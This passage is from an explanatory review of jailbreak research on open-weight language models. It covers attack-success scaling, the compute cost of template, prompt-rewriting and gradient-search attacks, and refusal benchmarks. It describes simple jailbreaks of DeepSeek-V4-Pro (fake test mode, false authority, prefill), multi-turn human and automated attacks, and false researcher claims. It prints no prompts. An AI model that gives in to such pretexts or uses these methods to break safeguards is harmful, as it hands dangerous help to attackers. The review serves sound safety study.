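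The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 AdvBench requests, mainly on two open-weight Qwen models. Most of the tries added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. The exponent kept growing with the number of tries, from about 0.1 at the start to more than 2 after a few hundred. Biroli's alternative assumes a different spread of chances, with fewer requests that are almost impossible to break. Its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, against 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method on the two models. But the fit used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of 100 noisy versions), three times as many as the 10,000 tries whose result it predicted.

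After many tries, further success depends on the hardest requests, because the attack has already worked on the others. Up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never produced an answer that a stricter judge counted as harmful. A more lenient judge counted nearly all the requests as successes, but a human check found that only 14% of the answers that judge had flagged from one model were harmful.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that an adversarial prompt can change the form of the curve. Without one, the failing share falls as a power of the number of tries. With a strong one, it falls exponentially, which is much faster:

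$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(k) \sim C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

The extra factor appears when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on each try, which $\mu$ measures. Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the size of the test set, because any finite list has a hardest request and the curve becomes exponential once only that request is left. This explanation fits Biroli's own data well, but it may not explain Halder and colleagues' results, because they used prompts optimised against the model, which Biroli's theory doesn't cover.

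### Counting computation instead of tries

Tries vary widely in the computing effort they take. One step of gradient search runs the model more than a hundred times, while a template attack runs it once. Cryptographers have long rated a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to jailbreaks by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

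Running a model with $N$ weights on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and computing gradients takes about twice as many again. The researchers used this rule to price three attacks:

| Attack | What one step does | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Templates (JailBroken) | Sends the request plainly or in one of several fixed disguises, chosen at random | $2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$ |
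| Prompt rewriting (PAIR) | Has a second model rewrite the prompt in light of the last answer | The same, plus $2N_A L_A$ |
| Gradient search (GCG) | Uses gradients to propose 128 changes to a suffix and keeps the best | Template cost, plus $131 \cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}$ |

The target model has $N_M$ weights, the judge has $N_J$ and the rewriting model has $N_A$. The lengths are $L_{\text{gen}}$ for the answer, $L_J$ for the judge's text, $L_A$ for the rewriting model's text and $L_{\text{opt}}$ for the prompt with its suffix. The 131 is the 128 candidates plus an allowance of three for the gradients.

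Each attack had up to ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. For each limit from one to ten steps, the researchers recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded (the risk) and the average number of operations used per request. Plotting risk against operations gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, the average number of operations per request at which the attack has first succeeded on half the requests. The researchers ran everything ten times on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with Llama-3.1-8B as judge.

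The ten models include four training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Two more are Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. These are the HarmBench results for those nine, with compute in trillions of operations:

| Model | Compute to 50% risk: gradient / rewriting / templates | Success within ten steps: gradient / rewriting / templates |
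|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, pretrained only | 59.3 / 11.2 / 9.2 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on examples | not reached / not reached / 52.4 | 31% / 42% / 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 / 79.9 / 40.9 | 52% / 75% / 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 / 72.4 / 25.7 | 54% / 79% / 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 / 15.5 / 8.2 | 99% / 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 / 33.9 / 13.4 | 81% / 97% / 98% |
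| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 / 38.9 / 22.8 | 73% / 97% / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached / 31.3 / 21.2 | 36% / 98% / 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 / 44.8 / 24.5 | 67% / 75% / 83% |

On all nine models, templates needed the least computation to reach 50%, while gradient search either needed the most or failed to reach 50%. The ratios between attacks are more reliable than the totals. The formulas and text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give imply that a single template try on an 8-billion-weight model should take about 36 trillion operations, yet the pretrained Tulu model reaches 50% at 9.2 trillion. The gradient figure for that model is too low by a similar factor.

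None of these attacks takes much computing time. A gradient run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. Templates and rewriting took under 20 seconds.

### Training stage, model size and safety training

Tulu 3 resisted attacks best after supervised training on examples, and each later stage made it more vulnerable to templates. The templates' success rate rose from 50% after supervised training to 67% after preference training, then to 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Developers normally release the model from the last stage, which here was the easiest to break with templates.

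This looks like the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found. Preference pairs gave their small models the strongest refusals, but those pairs taught refusal specifically. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that Tulu's preference data covered few adversarial prompts, and that the final stage may reward correct answers at the expense of refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but they didn't test either.

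Model size mattered far more for gradient search than for templates. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for gradient search and only 2.8-fold for templates. The template figure is low partly because the total includes the judge, which has 8 billion weights whichever model is under attack and uses most of the compute in a template try. If attackers read the answers themselves, the compute would rise much faster with model size. The success rates don't depend on how compute is counted, and they also support the conclusion. Within ten tries, templates broke 94% of requests on the 7B model and 99% on the 0.5B model.

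Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to prompt rewriting but more vulnerable to gradient search. The training, called SafeRL, is a round of reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. It cut the success rate of prompt rewriting from 98% to 75% and barely affected that of templates. The success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%, and on JailbreakBench it rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that gradient search finds strings of tokens unlike anything in the safety training. This explains why the training might not help against gradient search, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. For an attacker who picks the best of the three attacks, the success rate fell from 98% to 83%, a fairly modest improvement in safety.

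The gain also varied by type of harm. With templates, breaking half the harassment requests on the SafeRL model took about five times as many operations as breaking half the cybercrime requests. For cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and illegal activities, attackers had more success per operation against the safety-trained model than against the original. The researchers suspect that safety training data covers some kinds of harm much better than others.

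The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, stood in for a hosted model whose weights the attacker can't see. The researchers ran gradient search on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and reused the resulting suffixes on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The curve flattened after the first few steps, so more searching on the small model would probably have added little.

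The figures for prompt rewriting are probably too high. The judge received the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it couldn't detect when the subject had changed. In one example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, a request about piracy had become a question about sharing open-source software by the tenth step. The model gave a harmless answer, and the judge counted it as a successful attack.

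### Ten steps against five hundred

The largest doubt about these results is whether the gradient search ran long enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed ten steps with 128 candidates each, a total of 1,280, or 0.5% of the 256,000 that GCG usually tries over 500 steps. The suffix starts as a string of exclamation marks, and in their printed example several of them remained at the end. "Not reached" in the table therefore means only that the attack had not broken half the requests within ten steps.

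Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran the attacks closer to their normal settings on ten open-weight models and also counted computing operations. On average, gradient search succeeded on 28% of requests and prompt rewriting on 13%, the reverse of the order Ehghaghi and colleagues found. Their judge compared each answer with the original request, so prompts that drifted from it would have counted as failures, which may explain part of the difference. An attack that combines a fixed template with a randomly improved suffix beat both, at 89%, and was also the most effective for the amount of computation it used. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 10% for gradient search, 4% for prompt rewriting and 97% for the combined attack.

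A third comparison also found gradient search inefficient. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted curves of success against operations for four kinds of attack. Prompting attacks tended to be more efficient than optimisation attacks. The advantage of rewriting over gradient search is therefore uncertain, but a good template seems to keep its advantage in longer runs.

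A full gradient run is worth the money only for requests on which the available templates almost never work. By the formulas above, one such run on an 8-billion-weight model costs as much as about 11,000 template tries. If each try has even a 0.03% chance of success on a request, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 11,000 will succeed.

Some models refuse nearly all such attempts. In tests by Fang and colleagues, half of 30 published attacks never succeeded against gpt-oss-120b, and repeating an attack doesn't help if it has no chance of working. Finding a different attack may take a skilled person's time, which a count of operations leaves out. The templates in *Risk Under Pressure* seem to take so little effort partly because other people had already written and published them.

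## How well do open-weight models resist direct requests and copied jailbreaks?

Current open-weight models refuse nearly all direct requests for help with the most serious harms. FAR.AI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of the direct requests in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that its recent models do so well on its standard set of disallowed requests that the set is no longer useful for measuring progress. OpenAI has also written a harder set of long conversations that resemble real use, on which gpt-oss generally did clearly better than o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models.

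### Where direct requests still work

Refusal rates can be much lower when the requests cover more subjects. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from a firm called Superagent, compares three open-weight models with the hosted model Claude Opus 4.8. Claude, Kimi and Nemotron refused between 96% and 99% of HarmBench requests, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 70.5%. On StrongREJECT, DeepSeek's score works out to about 98 out of 100, close to the others. The most likely reason for this gap is that HarmBench includes subjects such as misinformation, where DeepSeek's refusal training seems weaker than it is for weapons.

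The pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which tests how models respond to terrorist requests, found more serious gaps. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center. Each prompt was a single message with no jailbreak or follow-up. The models refused outright only 57% of the time. Two of the 27 were versions whose refusals had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would raise the refusal rate to about 61%, if every model received the same number of prompts.

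The models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. The article suggests developers trained refusals around the questions they expected. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so a model with public weights can do well on this kind of test.

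The pilot also varied the reason given for each request. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher but asked for the same technical content. Some of the answers to claimed researchers may be defensible, since real researchers ask such questions. But a model has no way to check the reason, so for many requests an attacker can get an answer by lying about their purpose, without an elaborate jailbreak.

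### Replays of old attack prompts

Models can also score very well against published jailbreaks, at least old ones. Superagent tested the models on JailbreakBench prompts from two automated attacks, PAIR (prompt rewriting) and GCG (gradient search). None of the prompts worked on Kimi K2.6, and almost none worked on Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave harmful answers to 11% of the PAIR prompts and, by the study's averages, about 2% of the GCG prompts.

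These figures are a poor guide to how well the models would withstand PAIR or GCG. Both attacks search for a prompt that succeeds against a particular model, while a replay only tests whether a prompt found against one model still works on another, usually a much newer one. Ubicloud also notes that the questions are public and that developers tune their models against them. A high score could mean that a model resists this kind of attack in general or that it has learned these particular prompts.

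OpenAI tested gpt-oss in a similar way, by inserting known jailbreaks into requests that the model should refuse. The gpt-oss models performed about as well as o4-mini, and OpenAI concluded that both are "relatively robust to known jailbreaks." That description seems fair, but it applies only to jailbreaks that are already known.

Superagent then had an AI agent invent attacks and revise them after each failure. It confirmed jailbreaks in five of 12 attempts on Kimi, two of 12 on Nemotron, nine of 12 on DeepSeek and one of 12 on Claude. The samples are tiny, and the scoring had changed, because harmful text in a model's visible reasoning now counted even if the final answer was a refusal. Still, Kimi's perfect score on the replays clearly didn't mean it was hard to jailbreak.

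### Three easy jailbreaks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Copied jailbreaks can be far more effective than they were in the replays. After DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tried three attacks that need no machine-learning expertise, through DeepSeek's own hosted service.

| Attack | What the attacker pretends | Text the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
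|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | The model is in an unrestricted test mode | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False authority | The user has special authorization | User's message and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | The model has already judged the request safe | Both messages and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every subject area. Attackers also need to spend this time only once, because the same wording works on the next request. The public jailbreak was written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and reused unchanged, so DeepSeek had either not tried to fix this weakness or had tried and failed.

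FAR.AI's write-up doesn't describe how the researchers judged the answers, so the difference between 99.6% and 100% may not be meaningful. A lenient judge might have counted some vague answers as harmful, but this probably doesn't explain the jump from zero, because a jailbroken model that kept nearly all its ability is unlikely to have given many vague answers.

Superagent tested the same model through the same service two months later, and its old PAIR prompts worked only 11% of the time. Both tests used copied, static attacks. The results may differ because the public jailbreak had already worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's immediate predecessor, which probably had similar refusal training. A copied jailbreak's age and the model it was written for may matter more than its sophistication.

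### The US government's tests

Earlier DeepSeek models had the same weakness. In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

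Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives slightly different figures of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, on subjects such as phishing and malware. The article says CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but that can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since the other three American models are only available as hosted services. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% may therefore come from filters around the hosted models rather than better refusal training.

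CAISI announced the results alongside a statement from the Commerce Secretary that American AI "dominates," and the White House has instructed it to evaluate Chinese models. The framing should be read with that political setting in mind, but there is little reason to doubt the 94%, because FAR.AI later got even higher rates on a newer DeepSeek model.

CAISI has also reported better results for a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. They sent the requests first plainly and then with a jailbreak, choosing the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. This imitates someone who copies jailbreaks much better than replaying one old set does, because a real attacker would also keep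 whichever jailbreak worked.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, whether they were asked directly or with a copied jailbreak. CAISI also counted how many of the details relevant to each request appeared in the answers. The best jailbreak tended to reduce that number, so the answers it did get were often less useful. CAISI ran the model from downloaded weights with no added filters, so the refusals came from GLM-5.2's own training. An open-weight model can evidently be trained to resist copied jailbreaks reasonably well.

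GLM-5.2 did worse when the requests looked less malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent and develop software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, which CAISI published in the same month, also found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development. Attackers may not need a jailbreak if they can present hacking as ordinary technical work.

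Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken. This seems to contradict CAISI's results, but the hackers may have been asking for exploits without stating a malicious purpose, or they may have had jailbreaks that weren't among CAISI's 30. Forum talk is weak evidence of how easily the model can be jailbroken, but it shows that people were exchanging advice on it within ten days of its release.

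### How elaborate everyday attempts are

Most people who try to get harmful text out of a model seem to write fairly ordinary messages. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. Some came from general chatbot users, and others from places where people deliberately test models' limits, such as testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers classed about 110,000 as jailbreak attempts and analysed a sample of roughly 104,000 conversations of all kinds.

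They compared successful attempts, failed attempts and normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, predictability and how well the text compresses. To express each difference they used Cliff's delta,

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are values drawn at random from the two groups. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, and even there a message from one group would be longer than a message from the other only about 60% of the time.

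The main weakness of the study is its definition of a jailbreak. A conversation counted as an attempt if software rated the user's text as toxic, and as a success if the model's text was toxic too. The study could therefore count an abusive rant as a jailbreak and miss a polite request for help with a weapon. Creo and colleagues chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in real conversations. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in chat logs, also reports that jailbreak prompts are hard to identify because they take many forms, can be spread over several messages and blend in with normal conversation.

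The measures also capture a text's style rather than its cleverness. A false claim to be a researcher, for example, is a short, simple sentence. Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on jailbreaks, but the DeepSeek test showed that a simple prompt can be very effective. The safer conclusion is that everyday attempts rarely look elaborate.

In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because those models are hosted, every user got the updates at once, which can't happen with weights that users have already downloaded.

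### Improvised and copied attempts

A casual attacker may improvise an attempt or copy one that took someone else real work. A model may resist improvised attempts well but copied ones hardly at all. Someone improvising against DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have started with direct requests, which failed on all the subjects FAR.AI tested. With no more skill, an attacker who copied a jailbreak from the right social media post would have succeeded every time.

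Once a jailbreak is widely shared, the time it took to develop adds very little to the effort of each attack. If one person spends 45 minutes developing a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the work averages less than three seconds per user. Creo and colleagues worry that ordinary users, who they think are unlikely to invent very sophisticated jailbreaks, could copy them from published research.

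A downloaded model's weights stay the same as more jailbreaks become public, so its resistance to copied jailbreaks can only get worse. Even a good test at release, like CAISI's, measures that resistance when it is probably at its best.

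## What do skilled people achieve over a whole conversation?

Skilled attackers usually need a conversation to get a jailbreak working. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt against a hardened open-weight model. The testers got harmful answers to 52% of requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8%. By early 2025, the best automated attack outperformed the human testers on the same model, with a success rate of 83%.

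### Why several messages help an attacker

A model answers each message in the light of everything that came before it. If $q_t$ is the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, the answer is

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MT-JailBench* that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and sits in a single message. Li and colleagues point out that developers also tend to do refusal training on short, single-turn conversations. An attacker can therefore spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless. The early messages establish an innocent subject, and the later ones ask the model to build on its own answers. By the time the aim is clear, the conversation is full of cooperative replies, which make another one more likely.

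Refusals also help the attacker, because they give some idea of which word or subject triggered them. The attacker can rephrase, or delete the refused message and continue from the point before it. Someone running a downloaded model can rewind this way as often as they like.

A conversation also gives an attacker more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, so five separate tries would do somewhat worse than that, but we can still infer little from the comparison about what the conversation itself added.

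*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by comparing one single-message attempt with one whole conversation for the same harmful aims. The conversations exposed more weaknesses, but a separate program generated the single messages, so part of the difference may come from how well each attack was written.

### The Scale AI study of 2024

Li and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested four versions of Meta's small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. RR and CYGNET use circuit breakers, LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA teaches the model to refuse even partway through an answer. CYGNET was available only through its developer's API.

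Most of the attackers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They worked through a chat window and could choose between three temperatures, but they couldn't access the weights or write the start of an answer. Each of 240 HarmBench requests went to one attacker. If that person succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch. A reviewer then checked the apparent successes, and a third attacker retried any that the reviewer rejected. GPT-4o made the final check and rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved.

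The automated side consisted of six attacks, including PAIR and GCG. The combined column below gives their any-attack rate.

| Hardened model | Skilled people | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (developers' figure) | 0.0% (developers' figure) |

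Li and colleagues tested three models against both human and automated attacks. People beat the six automated attacks combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, even though two of the six used the model's weights. Successful human attempts took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the model, and 92% of them needed more than one message.

The testers were experts in jailbreaking, not in the subjects of the requests. This mattered more when Li and colleagues asked them to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model trained to forget it. The testers spent 240 hours on 43 questions, with no time limit per attempt, and succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench models. Their success rate was still 25.6 points higher than that of the combined automated attacks.

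### The defence that looked stronger was weaker against people

CYGNET withstood automated attacks better than RR but did worse against people, who broke it on 70.4% of requests. Li and colleagues conclude that automated results don't necessarily predict how well a model will withstand human attackers.

This reversal depends on figures from CYGNET's own developers, who may have used a different system message. The other three models ranked in the same order of strength against human and automated attacks. But RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against automated attacks, while people did 24 points better against LAT than against RR. So the warning seems right even without CYGNET.

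The testers' comments suggest one reason why RR held up better. It produced gibberish when certain terms came up, and the attacker then had to go back or start again. With CYGNET, an attacker could often carry on after a refusal. Single-message attacks would not reveal this difference.

### What the comparison leaves open

Li and colleagues state that their study doesn't prove human attackers are better than automated ones. The people had whole conversations while every automated attack had a single message, so the study can't separate the effect of using humans from the effect of having more turns. They left out Crescendo, an existing automated attack that escalates gradually over several turns, because its code wasn't public.

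People also had a time limit but could send as many messages as they wanted, while the programs ran for a set number of steps. Human attacks cost orders of magnitude more, so the results might differ at equal cost. But a real attacker may care about only one request and spend days on it.

Best-of-N gives a rough idea of how much computing it takes to match skilled people. It needed up to 10,000 tries per request to do about as well against a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B as people did against RR.

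### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

A larger comparison of single messages with conversations came from the technology company Cisco in November 2025. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, automated both kinds of attack and found every model weaker in conversation:

| Model | Single-message success rate | Conversation success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
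| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Cisco sells AI security products and used one of them to run the test. In its announcement, it recommends that organisations adopt "advanced AI security solutions." Cisco describes the increase in its report as two- to tenfold, but the report's figures range from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4.

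The size of the gap is hard to interpret for other reasons. The two tests differed in their requests as well as in the number of messages. The single-message test used 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection, while the conversations covered 96 separate harmful aims, using five strategies and usually lasting five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and Chang and colleagues warn of errors in both directions.

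The differences between models are more informative, since every model faced the same attacker. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b had identical single-message rates, but their rates in conversation were 15 points apart. Gemma did better than both in conversation, despite doing worse with single messages. Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result in conversation to Google's attention to safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the test and may have been less able to follow a long conversation or give harmful help.

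The results by strategy fit the idea that attackers learn from refusals. Reframing a refused request was the most effective of the five strategies against Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, which were among the more resistant models. It was the least effective against Mistral, Llama and Qwen, perhaps because those models refused less often.

### Programs that hold the conversation

Scale AI's researchers soon built an automated attacker that imitates their human testers, described in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025). They got hosted models to help with jailbreaking and gave them nine strategies, most of them written by professionals. The attacking model plans, holds a conversation, reviews why it failed and tries again with the failed attempts in its context. Conversations of three or six turns worked best, depending on the attacker. In longer ones, the attackers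 drifted from their goal.

| Target | Skilled people | Model as attacker | Best algorithmic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 93.0% | 88.7% |
| RR | 51.7% | 32.5% | 83.3% |

These figures come from several studies with slightly different sets of HarmBench requests, so small differences mean little, but the change for RR is large. In 2024 people beat six automated attacks on that model by 43 points, and by early 2025 the best algorithm was ahead of people by 32. Scale AI acknowledged in its *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* announcement that the attacking model was not yet quite as good as a professional team. Kritz and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the attacker and reached a 97.5% success rate on GPT-4o, level with people. The earlier attackers had also gotten Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, to give harmful answers to over 93% of requests.

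An attacker of this kind doesn't need much human preparation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models one set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations about 70 harmful requests. They counted only the most detailed answers, which a layperson could follow. At least one attacker obtained such an answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, from Qwen3 30B on 71%, from Llama 3.1 70B on 33%, and from the hosted model Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 had given such answers only 4% of the time.

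The choice of attacking model mattered as much as the choice of target. DeepSeek-R1, itself an open-weight model, succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, partly because its messages to the target repeatedly included explanations of its strategy.

### How much the conversation contributes

Many published success rates for automated conversations are too high. Zhang and colleagues ran five such attacks under the same conditions, with at most ten interactions per request, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On Llama-3-8B, FITD's success rate fell from 93.1% to 22.6%. Crescendo's fell from 61.0% to 45.9%, which made it the strongest of the five.

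Crescendo and the runner-up, XTeaming, adapt each message to the model's last reply, while the other three attacks use messages planned in advance. This suggests that adapting to replies helps, though the attacks also differ in other ways. A combination of the two was more successful than either alone on 19 of 21 models, including every open-weight model tested.

Planning a conversation in advance can work if the attacker has had enough training. *SEMA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes all its messages before seeing any reply. *MJ* (2026) trains attackers to choose each turn and reports large gains over untrained methods. The untrained conversational attacks it tested had average success rates from 6% to 73%, compared with 39% to 64% for single-message attacks, so adding turns doesn't necessarily make an attack more effective.

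Trained attackers often don't need the later turns. In *PsychJail* (2026), the median success came on the first message, and the average was below 1.4 messages for all four targets. People in the Scale AI study nearly always needed more, presumably because a trained attacker has done its trial and error before the conversation starts.

Single messages can also compete with conversations. *SRTJ* (2026) reports that its one-message attack beat ActorBreaker, the best conversational attack in its comparison, on all but one of four models, Llama-3-8B. But ActorBreaker was among the weakest attacks in Zhang and colleagues' test, so beating it is a fairly weak test. *M2S* (2025) instead turns successful human conversations into single prompts that anyone can copy.

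### Whether people still have an advantage

In a large set of public hacking challenges, automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). The challenges included tasks other than getting past refusals. The manual figure covers everyone who took part, so it is a better measure of typical users than of skilled ones. Nasr and colleagues, who ran their own red-teaming competition, warn that such averages can understate what people can do, because most submissions may come from beginners.

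Skilled people still seem to be better at finding new kinds of attack. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that people came up with some tactics, including attacks over several turns, that did not emerge naturally from automated methods. Automated attackers then reuse these discoveries, as Scale AI's did.

Panfilov and colleagues expect this human contribution to become less effective as models improve. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success depended on the gap in general ability between the two. Their median curve is

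$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An attacker who is exactly as capable as the target should succeed on about 31% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues give a human attacker a score of 89.8%, so against a model that scores 95% the predicted rate is about 11%.

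The forecast represents a person's ability with a fixed test score and assumes that four automated attacks, only one of them conversational, represent what people do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and reuse tricks across requests. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than their capability predicted, so safety training matters separately from capability. Weak safety training can presumably make a model easier to break than its capability predicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out a year after the forecast, and a copied jailbreak still worked on it every time.

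## How do automated attacks find a prompt that works?

Automated attacks work by trial and error. A program generates a prompt, tests it on the target model, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next one. It repeats these steps until a prompt works or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues treat gradient search, trained attackers, genetic algorithms and even human testers as versions of this loop.

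These attacks differ most in how much information they get from a failed attempt. Gradient search measures how close the model came to complying. A language model that rewrites prompts can infer a possible cause from the text of the refusal. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may get only a score, and it can't improve if every attempt scores zero.

Some published attacks skip part of the loop. Fang and colleagues describe programs that write one prompt and stop, others that generate several and keep the best, and others that revise prompts by their own rules without querying the target. They classify the disguise separately from the search, as a rewording, a story or role, a structured format such as code, an encoding that the model has to undo, or a mixture of these.

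### Gradient search

The best-known automated attack is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which the program is free to change. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $t_1, \ldots, t_H$ are the tokens of an agreeing opening, the program tries to minimise

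$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})$$

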